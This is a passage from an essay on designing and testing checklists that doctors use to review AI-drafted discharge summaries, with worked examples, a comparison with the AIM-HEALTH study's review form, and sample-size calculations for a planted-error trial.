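| Require an answer to every item | Survey experiments, which did not measure accuracy |
| Name exactly what to check | A chemotherapy simulation, for some types of error |
| Make passing an item as much work as flagging it | Beck's experiment with online workers, in which the equal version was quick both ways |
| Answer with the value, not "checked" | Cockpit observation and expert judgment |
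| Put critical items first | Expert judgment, with conflicting survey evidence on position |
| Ask one thing per item | Expert opinion |
| Keep the list short | Expert opinion |

Plausible advice about forms and screens can turn out to be wrong. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* gives an example from the SAFER Guides, which cover the safe use of electronic health records in the United States. The 2016 edition recommended that clinicians be able to open only one patient's record at a time. Experts reasoned that someone who switched between open records during an interruption might enter an order for the wrong patient. A randomised trial and several other studies then found that the restriction did not reduce such errors. Clinicians also reported getting around it in risky ways, such as borrowing a colleague's login. The new edition drops the recommendation.

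Advice on saving time can also conflict with advice on making people examine the output. *Design and content of health facility routine data recording and reporting forms*, a review of forms for the care of mothers and children, found that tick boxes took the least time and mental effort, followed by drop-down menus and then free text. It recommends the low-effort formats wherever possible. These suit a nurse recording a blood pressure they have just measured. On a review form, however, part of the effort is the check itself. A box for a number may be a fair compromise, since it takes less writing than free text but still requires the reviewer to find the number.

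### Four items for a discharge summary

The hypothetical hospital summary introduced earlier had four errors. It included an invented penicillin allergy, listed a heart drug at 50 milligrams instead of 25, changed a note about possibly stopping warfarin to "warfarin stopped", and left out the repeat lung scan. A doctor could complete a checklist made of the weak items below and still miss all four. Each rewritten item targets one error.

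| Weak item | Evidence-demanding item | Likely time | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medications accurate: yes/no" | "Enter the discharge dose of each changed drug from the medication chart, and the date of the order" | 2 min | The wrong dose belongs to a drug that nobody changed |
| "Allergies correct: yes/no" | "For each allergy in the draft, enter the date and author of the note that first records it" | 2 min | The first note is an AI draft that nobody corrected |
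| "Treatment changes correct: yes/no" | "For each drug the draft lists as started or stopped, copy the whole sentence that records the decision" | 3 min | A later note reversed the decision |
| "Follow-up complete: yes/no" | "Before opening the draft, list every test, appointment and result due after discharge. Then find each one in the draft" | 5 min | The doctor lists items from memory and forgets the one that the draft omits |

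The times are guesses for a patient with four changed drugs, two allergies in the draft, three drugs started or stopped, and a few follow-up items. They allow half a minute to find something in the chart and a minute to find it in the notes.

For the medication item, the doctor enters 25 milligrams from the chart, and the software can compare that with the 50 milligrams in the draft, so the doctor doesn't have to notice the mismatch. This should raise the detection share in the earlier model as well as execution. Entering the dose also takes the same time whether the draft is right or wrong, so the doctor has no reason to prefer a pass.

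Limiting the item to changed drugs keeps the check short for a patient who takes twelve drugs. But if the heart drug was an old prescription that nobody changed in hospital, the doctor would have no reason to look it up. A hospital that found many errors in unchanged prescriptions would need to widen the item and accept that each review would take a few minutes longer.

The allergy item is harder to complete when the draft is wrong, because the doctor has to search for a note that does not exist. The form therefore needs to accept "not found" and hold the summary until someone resolves it. The doctor can't use this item to find an allergy that the draft leaves out, because the check starts from the allergies in the draft.

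Copying the whole sentence about warfarin would put "consider stopping warfarin if bleeding recurs" next to "warfarin stopped", though the doctor would still have to notice the difference. If the form asked only for a page number, the doctor could find the word "warfarin" on the right page and move on. Typing out the whole sentence takes longer than entering a page number. Pasting it would be quicker but would let a hurried doctor complete the item without reading the sentence.

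The follow-up item reverses the usual order by asking the doctor to list the follow-up a patient needs before reading the AI's draft, because a doctor who has just read a fluent summary may well think only of the follow-up it mentions. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance in Buçinca's experiment, though the benefit for discharge summaries is a guess. The software should hide the draft until the doctor has saved the list, or some doctors will open the draft first and copy its follow-up section.

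A doctor filling in a blank form can easily forget where to look, so the form could also name places to check, such as radiology reports, specialists' letters and pending blood tests. With that prompt, the doctor would probably open the radiologist's report and find the request for a repeat scan. The doctor could still miss follow-up recorded in an unusual place.

None of the four items covers the summary's remaining error, the faulty inference about the patient's kidneys. That error may be better left for a specialist to review.

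### Whether twelve minutes is worth it

The rewritten items take about 12 minutes, while the weak ones take perhaps 20 seconds. If an escaped error again takes up 600 minutes, as in Lijo's example, and the items catch every error of the kinds they cover, the checks are worthwhile when more than 2% of summaries (12/600) contain such an error. If the checks catch only 60% of those errors, the break-even rate rises to about 3.3% (12/360).

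Those rates are low compared with the share of faulty drafts in studies of AI medical notes. But the ten-hour figure is made up, and most of the errors in those studies did little or no harm. Minutes are a poor measure of a patient's injury from a wrong dose, and some errors, such as a wrong date, may do no harm. The time the hospital would spend on checking is more predictable. A department that discharges 20 patients a day would spend four hours a day on the four items. If it doesn't make room for that time, doctors will probably start copying doses from the draft.

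A hospital could save time by requiring the entries only for high-risk drugs or patients, or by showing the medication chart beside the item. Filling in the dose automatically would save more time, but then the doctor would only be confirming a pre-filled checklist.

### The form in the AIM-HEALTH study

A study in Italy is using a much broader form on a similar kind of document. At a large public hospital in Brescia, an AI uses each patient's official discharge report and a transcript of the discharge interview to write a plain-language companion to the report, adapted to how well the patient understands health information. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026) describe the plan for 200 heart and kidney patients in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*. Data collection began on 29 May 2026.

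The treating doctor must approve each document before the patient gets it, and the form sorts any errors into seven categories. The table compares these categories with the errors that the four rewritten items would catch.

| AIM-HEALTH category | What the four items cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Doses of changed drugs, treatment changes | Diagnoses, test results |
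| Omissions | Missing tests and appointments | Missing warnings about side effects |
| Hallucinations | Invented allergies and treatment changes | Invented diagnoses, advice that departs from guidelines |
| Linguistic issues | – | Jargon, vague wording, unsafe simplification |
| Contradictions | Conflicts with the sources on the subjects listed | Conflicts between sections of the draft |
| Presentation errors | – | Illogical order |
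| Formatting errors | – | All |

The Italian form has far better coverage. Its purpose explains part of the difference, since an ambiguous instruction is more dangerous in a document for patients than in one for another doctor. But its categories are for recording errors the doctor has already found. As Pelizzari and colleagues describe it, the form does not require the doctor to enter a dose from the official report or to say where they looked, so a doctor could truthfully record finding no hallucinations after reading only the AI's document.

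Reporting an error also takes more work than reporting none. For each category in which the doctor reports an error, the form asks further questions about its subtype and its severity on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers are useful to the researchers, who want to improve the system, but the extra work gives a busy doctor a reason to overlook a small problem. The researchers could reduce that temptation by asking the doctor for only a one-line description and having someone else classify the error afterwards.

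The order of the steps matters too. The doctor first decides whether the document is suitable, suitable with minor corrections or not suitable, and only then completes the detailed form. A page of reassuring answers therefore can't make the doctor more lenient, as the disclosure checklist seems to have made the Dutch auditors. But a doctor who discovers a missing appointment while filling in the form has to reverse their decision. If the items demanded evidence, the doctor would need to look it up before deciding, since the decision should depend on it.

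The four items would be better with a question like the Italian form's about whether an inaccuracy or omission came from the discharge report or the interview rather than from the AI. A doctor who copies a wrong dose from the medication chart will find that it matches the draft and pass it. A question about whether the chart itself looks right would at least let the doctor raise a doubt.

### Testing a checklist with planted errors

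If the Italian doctors record few omissions, the AI may have made few or the doctors may have missed them. As a partial safeguard, Pelizzari and colleagues plan to have experts who took no part in the original reviews re-examine a sample when each unit has completed about 30%, 60% and 100% of its documents. Comparing their findings with the doctors' would give a rough estimate of the share of errors the doctors catch, although the experts could miss the same errors.

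Planting errors is a more reliable way to test a checklist. The test could use old discharge summaries that two clinicians have checked against the full record and corrected, so that the only errors left are the planted ones. Someone who did not write the checklist should choose the errors and include kinds that no item covers. If every planted error matches an item, the test can't show what the checklist misses and will make it look better than it is.

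The reviewers, assigned at random, would then work in one of three ways:

- With the evidence-demanding items.
- With the weak yes-or-no items.
- By free review, with the same records available and the same total time.

All groups need the same total time because anyone might find more errors with 12 extra minutes. The free-review group may finish early, so the researchers should record how long each person spends. Including the yes-or-no group shows whether the wording makes a difference or whether any list on the same subjects would work as well.

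Reviewers should mark every statement they think is wrong, so that the researchers can count how many correct statements are flagged by mistake. Items that demand evidence could cause another kind of false alarm, when a reviewer copies the wrong line of the chart and then changes a dose that was right. The researchers could also have the software log which sources each reviewer opens, to distinguish checks the reviewer skipped from errors the reviewer missed despite checking.

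The overall detection rate depends on the mix of errors. If half of the planted errors are wrong doses, a checklist that helps reviewers catch wrong doses will look good overall. Results should therefore be reported separately for each kind of error, especially since specific wording helped White's nurses with some errors but not others.

A test on the first day shows how people use a new list while someone is watching. To find out whether they keep making the checks, the researchers would have to test the same people again with new drafts after perhaps six months of routine use. The free-review group should take the second test too, because if everyone has got worse, the checklist is not the cause. Planting errors in copies of old records is safer than planting them in current patients' summaries. Using current summaries would be more realistic, but dangerous unless the software holds each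 one until someone has removed the error.

### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose that free review catches a third of the planted errors, about the share that Biro's physicians caught, and that the hospital would adopt the checklist if it raised this to a half. Suppose also that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with the usual 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, the number of planted errors that each group needs to review is roughly

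(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 1/3 and 1/2, this comes to 134 errors per group. But the formula assumes that each error is caught or missed independently, and a careful reviewer will tend to catch more of them all. If each person reviews six planted errors, and the results for any two have a correlation of 0.1, the number of errors must increase by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5. Each group then needs 201 errors, which takes 34 reviewers. Comparing the evidence-demanding items with free review would take 68 people, and adding the yes-or-no group would bring the total to 102.

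The correlation is an assumption, and a small pilot could provide a better figure. The size of the improvement matters more. To detect a rise from 33% to 43%, each group would need about 370 errors before the adjustment, and the two main groups would need about 185 reviewers between them. With 200 documents, the Italian study will estimate a share near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough for the study's purpose, which is to describe how many documents the doctors approve, but comparing two ways of reviewing needs a separate design.

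Time is another constraint. If each reviewer gets 20 drafts, six of them with one planted error, answering the rewritten items alone takes four hours per person. Errors in 30% of drafts would keep reviewers suspicious, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the test would probably overstate how well reviewers do at work. With errors in 5% of drafts, each reviewer would need 120 drafts to meet six errors, which would take 24 hours for the items alone.

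Measuring the effect on each kind of error separately also requires a larger sample. If the 201 errors are divided equally among four kinds, each group reviews only about 50 missing follow-up items, too few to show reliably that the checklist's follow-up item works unless its effect is very large. In the repeat test, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% after six months would take about 384 errors on each occasion, nearly twice as many as the checklist group reviewed the first time, though comparing each reviewer with their own earlier result should reduce that number somewhat. To reach these numbers, several hospitals could share one set of faulty summaries and contribute a few reviewers each, which would also show whether the list works outside the ward that wrote it.
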